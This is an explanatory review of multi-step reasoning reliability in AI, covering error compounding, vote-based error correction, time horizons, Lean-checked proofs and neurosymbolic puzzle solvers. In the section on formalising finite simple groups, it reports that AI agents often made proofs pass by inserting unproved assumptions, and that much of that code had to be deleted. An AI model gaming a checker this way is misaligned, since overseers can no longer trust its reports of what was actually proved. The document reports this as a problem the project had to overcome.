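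If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But a model doesn't have to add a list of numbers in order. It can add groups separately and then combine the totals, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, so 2,176 measures how much work GPT-5 can do reliably, not how deep a chain it can follow.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) applies the same idea to Tower of Hanoi. Models had to write the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c increased, as it had in Apple's study, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

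A constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's results, though. A model that typically makes its first error around move 40 or 50 should complete only half to two-thirds of 31-move puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Some of the errors must therefore depend on the size of the puzzle or on how the model approaches it.

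### A million moves without an error

If small errors are the problem, catching them before the next step should remove the limit. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that does not write long reasoning.

Each call to the model handled a single move. The prompt contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. A program passed that position to the next call, so no prompt contained thousands of earlier moves or any earlier mistakes.

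The program requested the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the first three replies agreed, voting ended. If they split two to one, two more votes for the leading answer would end it.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that puts the wrong answer k votes ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that puts the right answer k ahead, and that one is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is therefore

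p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run.

| Lead required | Perfect run if 1 reply in 1,000 is wrong | Perfect run if 1 reply in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 35% | 0% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | over 99.99% | 99% |

The required vote lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. Voting on larger pieces of work is far less efficient because the computation needed to reach agreement grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one error per 1,000 moves, a reply covering 3,000 moves would be entirely correct only about 5% of the time. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on long sums.

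The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model got a particular move wrong every time, no amount of voting would correct it. Meyerson and colleagues found that replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. They therefore discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format and asked the model again. This had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two replies were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the whole run finished without an error.

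Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate on single moves and found that it hardly changed with the number of disks. Taller stacks are therefore not much harder when each move is a separate task. *LEAD* also reports a benefit from isolating steps on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the strategy supplied.

Factors other than voting also helped. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves would complete 77% of eight-disk puzzles without voting. Gemini consistently failed at that size when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for a few moves at a time. Meyerson and colleagues' prompts also supplied the strategy and asked for only one move.

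Meyerson and colleagues' result shows that the models in Apple's study failed because they were not reliable enough at each step, at least on Tower of Hanoi. It is not evidence that GPT-4.1-mini can plan a million moves, since people had already divided the task into steps and chosen the strategy. The result also leaves open how a system could divide the task for itself.

### Three tasks with different ceilings

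The error rate per step may be quite different on procedures other than Tower of Hanoi. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures it on three tasks, each with 5 to 50 steps. In the first, the model rotates and shifts the contents of a three-by-three grid. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, ten people form alliances and rivalries, and each new relationship can imply others. For example, if two people are allied, a new ally of one becomes an ally of the other.

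They ran 40 trials at each length and fitted the formula p^N to the results, where N is the number of steps.

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.9% | 98.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.0% | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek | 92.4% | 95.5% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.4% | 76.7% | Too low to estimate |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.8% | 63.4% | Too low to estimate |

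Claude still got 55% of the variable problems right at 50 steps. On the alliance problems, it scored 35% at five steps and 5% at ten, while every other model scored zero from ten steps onwards. When Claude got an alliance problem right, its written steps contained a mistake more than half the time.

Chapra and colleagues attribute the early collapse on alliances to the transformer architecture, which they argue handles such nested relations badly. Their follow-up tests count against this explanation. At 15 steps, Claude scored zero both normally and when told to restate every relation after each step. But labelling each person's place in the list raised the score to 20% without changing the architecture.

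A simpler explanation is that the steps differ in size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change many of them. If a step counted as correct only when all 45 pairs were right, 86.3% accuracy per step would correspond to 99.7% per pair. The CLUTRR results also show that a small network given relations as a graph can learn to combine them exactly.

The formula also fits less well than the study suggests. For Claude on the grid task, it predicts 48% at ten steps and 2.5% at 50, but the actual scores were 25% and 10%. This may be because some problems are much easier than others, so a few long ones remain solvable.

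The models were already old when the benchmark appeared in 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and Chapra and colleagues ran it without extended reasoning. They had no access to dedicated reasoning models and name this as the study's main limitation. Reasoning helped a lot in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, so the ceilings are probably weak evidence about current models.

### Measuring tasks by human time

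METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks mostly involve software.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original measurements. If tasks were chains of equally reliable steps, each doubling would mean that the error rate per step had halved.

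But the composition depth of a task that takes a person 27 hours is not known, because some of the time goes on reading or on independent pieces of work. Models can also run code and correct mistakes when a test fails, whereas an illegal move in Apple's study was final. A longer time horizon may therefore come from better recovery from mistakes or better knowledge, as well as from longer chains of correct steps.

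How long a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with time. Progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller advance than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

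The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

A 50% success rate is also far below what a long procedure needs if nobody checks the result. If the error rate is constant, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because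 those two have followed similar trends.

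## Logical proofs: trained networks, guided provers and proof checkers

Formal proofs are easier to check than most long procedures because a short program can verify whether each step follows from the ones before it, no matter who or what wrote the proof. A network can work alone without such a checker, guide a program that searches for proofs by fixed rules, or write a proof and submit each part to a checker.

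### Networks that write proofs unaided

Tong and colleagues built PITA, a collection of over 23 million statements that tests networks working alone. The statements are in propositional logic, which joins simple claims such as p and q with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". A search program wrote a proof for each statement, showing that it is true or false.

To prove "p implies (q or p)", the program assumes p, which leaves "q or p" to prove. If it tries q first, it gets stuck, goes back and proves p instead. This dead end counts towards the proof's depth. When measuring breadth, Tong and colleagues count "p implies q" and "q implies p" as one statement because they differ only in their letters. They count "p implies p" separately.

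Tong and colleagues divide PITA into four families, or splits. For each split, they fine-tuned language models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. They trained one version of each model to write the proof before its verdict and the other to give the verdict immediately.

| Split | Statements | Shape | Usually better on longer proofs |
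|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any propositional statement | Broadest, fairly shallow | Writing the proof |
| Imply | Built with "implies" alone | Broad, fairly shallow | Writing the proof |
| Or | Whether a claim occurs in a list joined by "or" | Narrowest | Immediate verdict |
| Pigeonhole | Whether pigeons limited to certain holes must share | Narrow, by far the deepest | Immediate verdict, by up to 50 points |

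The 50-point gap comes from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the largest that Tong and colleagues could train on the pigeonhole proofs. Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern.

The models that wrote proofs did worse on the deep splits largely because they ran out of time before finishing many of their proofs. An unfinished proof earns no credit for its correct steps, and longer proofs give a model more chances to take irrelevant steps.

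The deep splits may also be easier than their proofs suggest. Suppose three pigeons can each use only holes A and B. A proof that goes through every arrangement has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases, and with 20 pigeons it would have over a million. But counting the holes is enough to show that two pigeons must share. More generally, deciding whether every pigeon can have its own hole is a matching problem, which fast algorithms can solve. In the Or split, attention can compare a claim with every item in the list at once, while the written proof works through the list branch by branch. A model that answers immediately may therefore need far fewer dependent steps than the proof contains.

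The scores are also weak evidence of proof quality, because Tong and colleagues graded only the verdicts. When they replayed the written proofs in a proof checker, they found that some correct verdicts followed invalid proofs. The models had also learned by imitating the search program's proofs, including the dead ends. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning can develop their own methods, so they may not have the same trouble finishing.

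### A simpler task with the same trade-off

Tong and colleagues built a much simpler task to test whether the pattern was specific to PITA. The task is based on transitive inference, in which p implies r if p implies q and q implies r. It has B separate chains of D symbols, and each symbol in a chain implies the next. A network with a single layer of attention is given two symbols and must decide whether the first implies the second. It is trained on symbols that are close together and tested on symbols further apart.

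One version answers immediately, while the other first lists the remaining symbols in the second symbol's chain. Tong and colleagues measured how the results depend on the network's width H, or how many numbers it uses to represent each symbol.

| Measure | Immediate answer | Listing the chain first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on longer distances as chains are added | Falls as 1/B² | Stays the same |
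| Longest chains the network can learn | Grow as H | Grow as √H |
| Most chains the network can learn | Grows as H² | Grows as H² |

Making the network four times as wide thus lets it learn chains four times as long if it answers immediately, but only twice as long if it lists the chain first. Listing helps on distant pairs because the list contains the whole chain whether the pair is close or distant, so the network's input is similar in both cases. Lists that stopped at the first symbol worked substantially worse. But in a long list, the one symbol that matters makes up a smaller share of what attention averages, and is harder for the network to detect.

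Diluted attention causes the trouble in the simple task, but Tong and colleagues do not offer it as an explanation of the PITA results. Endless proofs are a major cause of the trouble in PITA. The simple task also requires little reasoning. All the false pairs came from different chains, so the network only had to recognise whether two symbols belonged to the same chain, without following the links or getting their order right.

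### A network that advises a prover

Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, studied syllogisms, which are arguments built from statements that all, none or some of one group belong to another, or that some do not. They distinguish two abilities that researchers often treat as one. A model that can infer "all a are c" from "all a are b" and "all b are c" shows recursiveness if it can extend the argument to a longer chain, ending in "all a are d". This is essentially the same as productivity. Compositionality, in their sense, is the reverse ability, where a model that can handle the long chain can also handle the short arguments inside it.

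Researchers fine-tuned two language models, FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini, to select the statements needed to prove a given conclusion. Models trained on simple arguments generalised reasonably well to longer ones. Models trained only on complex arguments did much worse on simple ones. Results varied widely between types of syllogism.

Too few layers or accumulated small errors can't easily explain failures on shorter problems. A model with enough layers for a long chain has enough for part of it. The failures fit better with limited training coverage, which can evidently leave gaps at shallow depths as well as deep ones.

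The hybrid combines the fine-tuned models with a symbolic prover. Suppose its collection of statements includes "all violinists are musicians", "all Austrians are Europeans" and "some violinists are not Europeans", and the prover has to show that some musicians are not Austrians. It can do this by assuming the opposite, that all musicians are Austrians. All violinists would then be Austrians and therefore Europeans, which contradicts the third statement.

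The prover could find this argument without help, but the search grows quickly. With 20 terms such as "violinists", there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible "all" statements to try as an intermediate step, and each choice leads to more. Up to 1,520 statements across all four forms might produce the contradiction. One neural model narrows the search by picking out the relevant statements. Another suggests a statement that might produce the contradiction, here "all violinists are Europeans".

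The prover's rules are sound, so they yield only conclusions that follow from the statements, and complete, so they can reach every such conclusion. Neural advice doesn't affect soundness, because the prover still has to derive each step. It doesn't affect completeness either, as long as the prover can return to the full collection of statements when a suggestion fails. That search always ends if there are finitely many terms. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues report that the hybrid remained efficient even with relatively small neural models.

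A mistake by the network therefore wastes time, whereas in the CLUTRR hybrids a misread relation could produce a wrong answer. The task partly explains this difference. The syllogisms put invented words into fixed sentence patterns, so translating them into logic was trivial.

### What Lean guarantees

Syllogisms are a tiny part of logic, and exhaustive search is infeasible for most of mathematics. Language models can propose much longer proofs, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check them. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A language model can write a proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel, the part of the program that verifies each inference, will reject any step that doesn't follow.

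The Lean developers promise "absolute correctness" on their website. The guarantee covers the proof of the statement as typed, which may not be the statement the user meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the typed statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it.

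A correct Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries.

Bugs can also matter. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in how Lean compiled an operation that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was far beyond the end of any real text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was not in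 the kernel. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this proof included an extra one, that the compiler is trustworthy. Lean's developers fixed the fault within days.

Lean's kernel has had a bug, according to Xena. Users can guard against such bugs with a tool called comparator. It checks that a proof establishes a given statement using only permitted assumptions, and it can run the proof through a second, independently written kernel.

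### Retrying until a step passes

A checker makes unreliable steps usable because the system can discard a failed attempt and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all m attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^m. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If each attempt at a proof step independently succeeds with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 1/1,024, or about 99.9%. The chance of completing 1,000 independent steps is then (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000, or about 38%.

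| Attempts allowed per step | 1,000 steps if p = 0.5 | 1,000 steps if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 38% | 0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 97% |

The system can stop at the first success, so at p = 0.5 it averages about two attempts per step, even when it is allowed 20. Longer proofs need only a slightly higher limit. With up to 30 attempts per step, the chance of completing a million steps is also 99.9%. Voting, which let a small model complete the million-move Tower of Hanoi, would not help at p = 0.5 if the wrong replies all agreed.

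The system also has to check each step before moving on. If it could submit only complete 1,000-step proofs, the chance of success would be 0.5^1,000, and it would need around 10^301 attempts.

The formula assumes that every step is possible and that attempts are independent. If a planned intermediate statement is false, p is zero and no number of attempts will prove it. As with voting, extra attempts add little if a model keeps making the same mistake. A checker verifies that a step is valid but not that it is useful, so checking alone would not have stopped the endless proofs in PITA. Retries solve unreliable execution but don't determine which steps to attempt.

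### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and relied on a large body of earlier mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write the first complete proof in Lean, and they took 11 days. Their proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code.

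According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the company's staff wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other mathematics or Lean code. They occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritise. The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof, so they did not have to discover the argument. They also adapted 106 files from two earlier human-led projects and built on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

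Their first attempts failed after some early success, when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the statements it depends on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform, describes the graph as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

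Suppose theorem T follows from lemmas A and B. One agent can prove that A and B imply T while others are still working on A and B, because Lean checks that proof using only the statements of the lemmas. A very deep proof thus becomes thousands of smaller tasks that agents can attempt in any order, provided someone has written down the right intermediate statements.

Writing those statements became a critical part of the work, and the agents did that too. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review, but a second reviewer found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about in general terms.

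Checking each theorem separately can miss circular reasoning. If A's proof relied on B and B's on A, both could pass although neither had been proved. Anthropic therefore recompiled all the theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. Comparator confirmed the statement and the assumptions, and a second kernel accepted every part of the proof.

Splitting up the work also produced a lot of repetition. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The line count therefore overstates how much reasoning the proof needed. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks the result reveals nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation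 can now do.

### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem lists the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

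Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to produce a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the proof follows the original human one and that the agents started from a blueprint of the argument.

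People seem to have been more closely involved than in the Fermat project. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles while engineers coordinated the agents. About 1.2 million lines came from Qiuzhen-CFSG, an earlier project to formalise parts of the classification.

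Early in the project, agents often proved a theorem by adding an unproved assumption. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusion followed from the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions. Later, dozens of agents completed only one milestone in a full day because the remaining tasks were too large for them to judge their own progress. Axiom divided the tasks further and required the agents to explain how the smaller results would combine. In both cases the agents could write valid proofs but had difficulty choosing what to prove.

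The published proof also contained mistakes. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the Lean proof had to depart from the literature, besides many minor errors. The most serious mistake was in John Walter's 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Walter assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always leads back to the same family, but the agents found a counterexample. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and used an idea of Solomon's from 1976 to prove the theorem another way. The agents proved a new result in group theory for this purpose, although Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter proof that doesn't need it.

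Checking that the Lean statement matches the classification theorem takes substantial work. The essential definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, run to about 5,600 lines, according to Xena. In November 2026, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked them. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. An error in defining one of the groups would probably leave a real group off the list, and the Lean statement would then be false and impossible to prove.

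Neither project measured how reliability changes with depth, and the number of theorems or lines is a poor guide to how deep a proof is. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, gives a more useful figure for a smaller project at Tsinghua University, which formalised four major theorems on the way to the classification. The proof of the last theorem involves 30,298 definitions and results, but the longest chain in which each depends on the one before has 458 levels. With an average of about 66 items per level, much of the work could be done in parallel, which made the system 4.2 times faster. Each item can still require many inferences, so the longest chain of individual logical steps is probably much longer than 458.

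## Visual puzzles: hybrids with logic inside the network

Symbolic provers and proof checkers start from symbolic statements, but a hybrid that solves a Sudoku from a picture must first recognise the printed digits, a task called symbol grounding. A common assumption is that such a system will compose well once it reads correctly, because rules work on any symbols. This held for Mohsenvand's network, which learned exact rules and combined family relations perfectly when it received the true graph. Other hybrids, however, build approximate rules into the network so that training can adjust the reading and the reasoning together.

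### Logic with degrees of truth

Training changes a network's weights by small amounts in whichever direction reduces its errors. In ordinary logic, a statement is either true or false, and a small change in a weight usually doesn't alter which, so the truth value doesn't show which direction is better. Differentiable logic instead gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) represents every object as a list of numbers. A predicate, such as "this image shows an 8", is a function, often a small neural network, that takes those numbers and returns a degree of truth. Training adjusts the weights to make the rules as true as possible.

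The word "and" then becomes a formula, commonly the Łukasiewicz rule, which gives "a and b" the value a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. Suppose a network assigns a truth value of 0.8 to the claim that one cell in a Sudoku row holds a 7, and 0.7 to the same claim about another cell in the row. "Both cells hold a 7" then has a truth value of 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so the rule against two 7s in one row is only half satisfied. Lowering either cell's value would satisfy the rule better, so training can adjust the network in that direction.

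The truth value of a combined statement falls quickly as more claims are joined. If each claim has a truth value of 0.9, each "and" subtracts 0.1, and the result reaches zero at ten claims. Multiplying the values, another common choice, gives p^N, the same formula as for compounding errors.

| Claims joined, each 0.9 true | Łukasiewicz "and" | Product "and" | Inputs that give the Łukasiewicz "and" a training signal |
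|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 1 in 120 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 in 3,628,800 |

The last column follows from a proof in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) that only a fraction 1/n! of possible inputs give a signal when n claims are joined. For all other inputs, the value stays at zero when one claim improves slightly. An average always gives a signal, but it is a lenient "and", since nine true claims and one false one score 0.9. Taking the logarithm of the product also avoids the problem, because the signal for each claim no longer depends on the others. But *logLTN* (2023) points out that this version can't handle some formulas, such as "either everything is P or everything is Q".

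### A Sudoku solver that revises its beliefs

A standard Logic Tensor Network checks all the rules once, which doesn't suit a puzzle where one deduction makes the next possible. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) therefore adds a loop.

An image network first gives each cell of the puzzle a probability for every digit. The system scores how well these probabilities satisfy the rules, using the Łukasiewicz "and" together with a kind of average for rules that cover many cells. It then adjusts the probabilities themselves, in three small steps, to satisfy the rules better. For example, if one cell almost certainly holds a 7, the probability of a 7 falls in the other cells of its row. Next, the system draws a nearly definite digit for each cell, with some randomness, and combines the result with the earlier probabilities. A small network then controls whether the system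 stops or begins another round.

Drawing definite digits keeps the degrees of truth from fading over many rounds, but, as with Mohsenvand's on/off bits, a wrong guess can be treated as fact in the next round.

Shahid and Rothe compared three training conditions:

- A "grounding-only" network went from the image to the finished solution in one step, and training scored only that solution.
- A "reasoning-only" system had the loop but received the correct symbols instead of an image.
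- The full system had both the image network and the loop. Training compared its beliefs with the finished solution after every round, for 5 to 20 rounds.

The grounding-only network and the full system both read about 95% of the training digits correctly. Shahid and Rothe then tested them on puzzles that differed from the training puzzles in one of three ways. KenKen is a puzzle like Sudoku in which the digits in groups of cells must also produce a given number by arithmetic.

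| Test | Grounding-only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clues use the digits 5–9, after training on 0–4 | 4 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| KenKen, after training on Sudoku rules alone | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need longer strategies, after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

The paper gives overall scores of 11.3% and 51.2%, although the full system's three scores average 50%.

On the test with new digits, neither system could name them. Shahid and Rothe explain that the full system still represented a 7 and an 8 differently, which is enough to apply a rule that two cells must differ. But a system that can't name a 7 can't write the correct solution, so a "solved" puzzle here presumably means one that obeys the rules.

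Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning doesn't emerge from grounding and needs its own training objective. Their comparison can't establish the second claim because, unlike the grounding-only network, the full system has a loop, applies the rules repeatedly while solving, and receives feedback after every round. Testing a system with the same loop but feedback only on the final answer would have separated these effects. The feedback also compares each round with the finished solution rather than the next correct step, so it doesn't directly teach deduction. The name "grounding-only" is misleading, because that network was also trained to produce solutions.

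Added rules probably explain part of the KenKen result. Shahid and Rothe wrote the arithmetic rules into the full system at test time, and they describe no such addition for the other network. The system still had to apply the new rules, but it didn't have to discover them. The study's rule set for hard puzzles also includes written rules for complex strategies, and it is unclear whether the system could use them in the test. A strategy rule combines several deductions into one, so supplying it would reduce the depth of reasoning the puzzle requires. The study also groups scores by difficulty rather than by number of rounds, so it is hard to tell how much deeper the successful solutions were.

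The reasoning-only system is a more direct test of the original assumption because it had no reading to do. It did worse than the full system, scoring 0.45 against 0.76 for satisfying the rules and 0.40 against 0.85 for iterative reasoning, and it solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50. Shahid and Rothe suggest that practice with uncertain readings made the full system's reasoning more robust. Correct symbols were not enough for this approximate reasoner, whereas an ordinary Sudoku program, which needs no training, would solve every puzzle whose clues it received correctly. The assumption is therefore reasonable for hybrids with exact, complete rules but unsafe for those that must learn to reason.

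### From small problems to large ones

Other hybrids have learned their rules on small problems and applied them to much larger ones. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that keeps tables of truth values for every property of every object and every relation between objects. Each layer updates these tables with a small network that uses the same weights for every pair of objects, so a rule learned in a family of 20 also applies in a family of 100. To evaluate a statement about "someone", the model takes the highest value among the objects, and for "everyone" it takes the lowest. The lowest of ten values of 0.9 is still 0.9, so the result doesn't fall just because there are more objects, although only one of the ten values then receives a training signal.

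After training on families of 20, the machine identified relations such as maternal great-uncle perfectly in families of 100. After training on at most 12 blocks or numbers, it rearranged 50 blocks and sorted 50 numbers with no failed attempts. A memory network without built-in logic never completed the blocks task.

The machine learned the rules itself, but Dong and colleagues supplied the relations as clean symbols, including the results of comparing every pair of numbers or block positions. They also chose the number of layers for each task and ordered the training from easy problems to hard ones.

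These tests mostly add objects rather than depth. Finding someone's great-uncle takes the same few deductions however many other relatives there are, and the number of layers limits how many deductions the machine can make in one pass. In path-finding, the test paths had four links, while the longest training paths had five. Sorting and stacking 50 items take more moves, an average of 45 and 84 respectively, but the machine chooses each move afresh from the current position. Dong and colleagues note that repeatedly swapping any two numbers that are in the wrong order would also sort a list.

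*Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hybrid that reads images of handwritten digits with a neural network and searches for logical rules that link the readings to the answers. Better readings help it find better rules, which it uses to correct the readings. It was trained on additions of three-digit numbers and tested on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of additions with every digit of the answer right.

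| Digits per number | Hybrid, new images | Expected at a constant error rate | Hybrid, images from training | LSTM (a recurrent network), new images | DeepProbLog, given the true rules, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | – | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 | 83% | 83% | 96% | 61% | 81% |
| 20 | 69% | 69% | 92% | 35% | Timed out |

The third column shows the results expected if the hybrid's error rate per digit stays the same as on five-digit numbers. The actual results match almost exactly, which suggests that a 20-digit carry chain was no harder per digit than a five-digit one. With images from training, the error rate is lower but still constant. The recurrent network became less reliable per digit as the numbers got longer.

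People supplied much of the structure here too. Every system received the digits one column at a time, starting with the units, which reduces long addition to repeating one short procedure. A purely neural system with an external memory scored 57% on 20-digit numbers presented this way, so the column order accounts for much of the success. The hybrid also started with 100 labelled digits and slots for passing information to the next column, but it had to learn the addition table and the carrying rule.

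After training on 500 examples of comparing two disks, the same method learned to choose the next move in Tower of Hanoi from five-disk positions. With seven or nine disks, it predicted 84% of five-move sequences correctly, compared with 74% for the LSTM. If errors are independent, that is about 97% accuracy per move, and the method would complete the 127 moves of a seven-disk puzzle about 1% of the time.

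### Reading errors, fixed rules and search

The chance of reading every symbol correctly falls as the number of symbols grows. If errors are independent, the hybrid's 69% on 20-digit additions corresponds to about 99.1% accuracy on each of the 40 images. On the same assumption, an exact solver would receive all 25 clues of a Sudoku correctly only 28% of the time at Shahid and Rothe's 95% accuracy. A Sudoku solver can detect some misreadings, because two 7s in the same row break a rule. Addition offers no such check, since any sequence of digits is a possible number.

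Training on final answers can also teach a system the wrong meanings. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still get every training answer right, because it must stop for both. Composition fails, and the mistake becomes dangerous, if someone reuses the system in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.

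Fixed rules limit what a hybrid can do, because someone has to choose the symbols and often the rules. If the system searches for its own rules, the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. The work of exact calculation with uncertain readings can also grow exponentially. DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, timed out on 20-digit additions although it had the correct rules. Each addition involves 40 images with ten possible readings each, which allows 10⁴⁰ combinations. Neural Logic Machines avoid exponential growth, but their tables still become large. A table of relations among three objects has 117,600 entries for 50 objects and nearly a billion for 1,000. Readable rules are even harder to find. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (2021) describes a successor to Neural Logic Machines that needed a stack of four machines with eight layers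 each for the blocks task.

Marra and colleagues reply that hybrids may still scale even when exact calculation is hard. A system can sample likely readings, stop once it has good enough bounds on the answer, or exploit the structure of the problem. Addition allows the last of these, because a solver can work through the columns in order and store only the carry.

### Prompted models as readers

Training a network to read symbols may no longer be necessary. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* that a large pretrained model can extract the symbols from a prompt, while an ordinary program does the reasoning. They compared the best prompted hybrid with the best trained one on five tasks. The prompted hybrid led by 39 percentage points on CLUTRR's family stories and 15 on questions about pictures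 of simple objects. The trained hybrid led by 11 points on sums of five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten arithmetic and 31 on identifying leaves.

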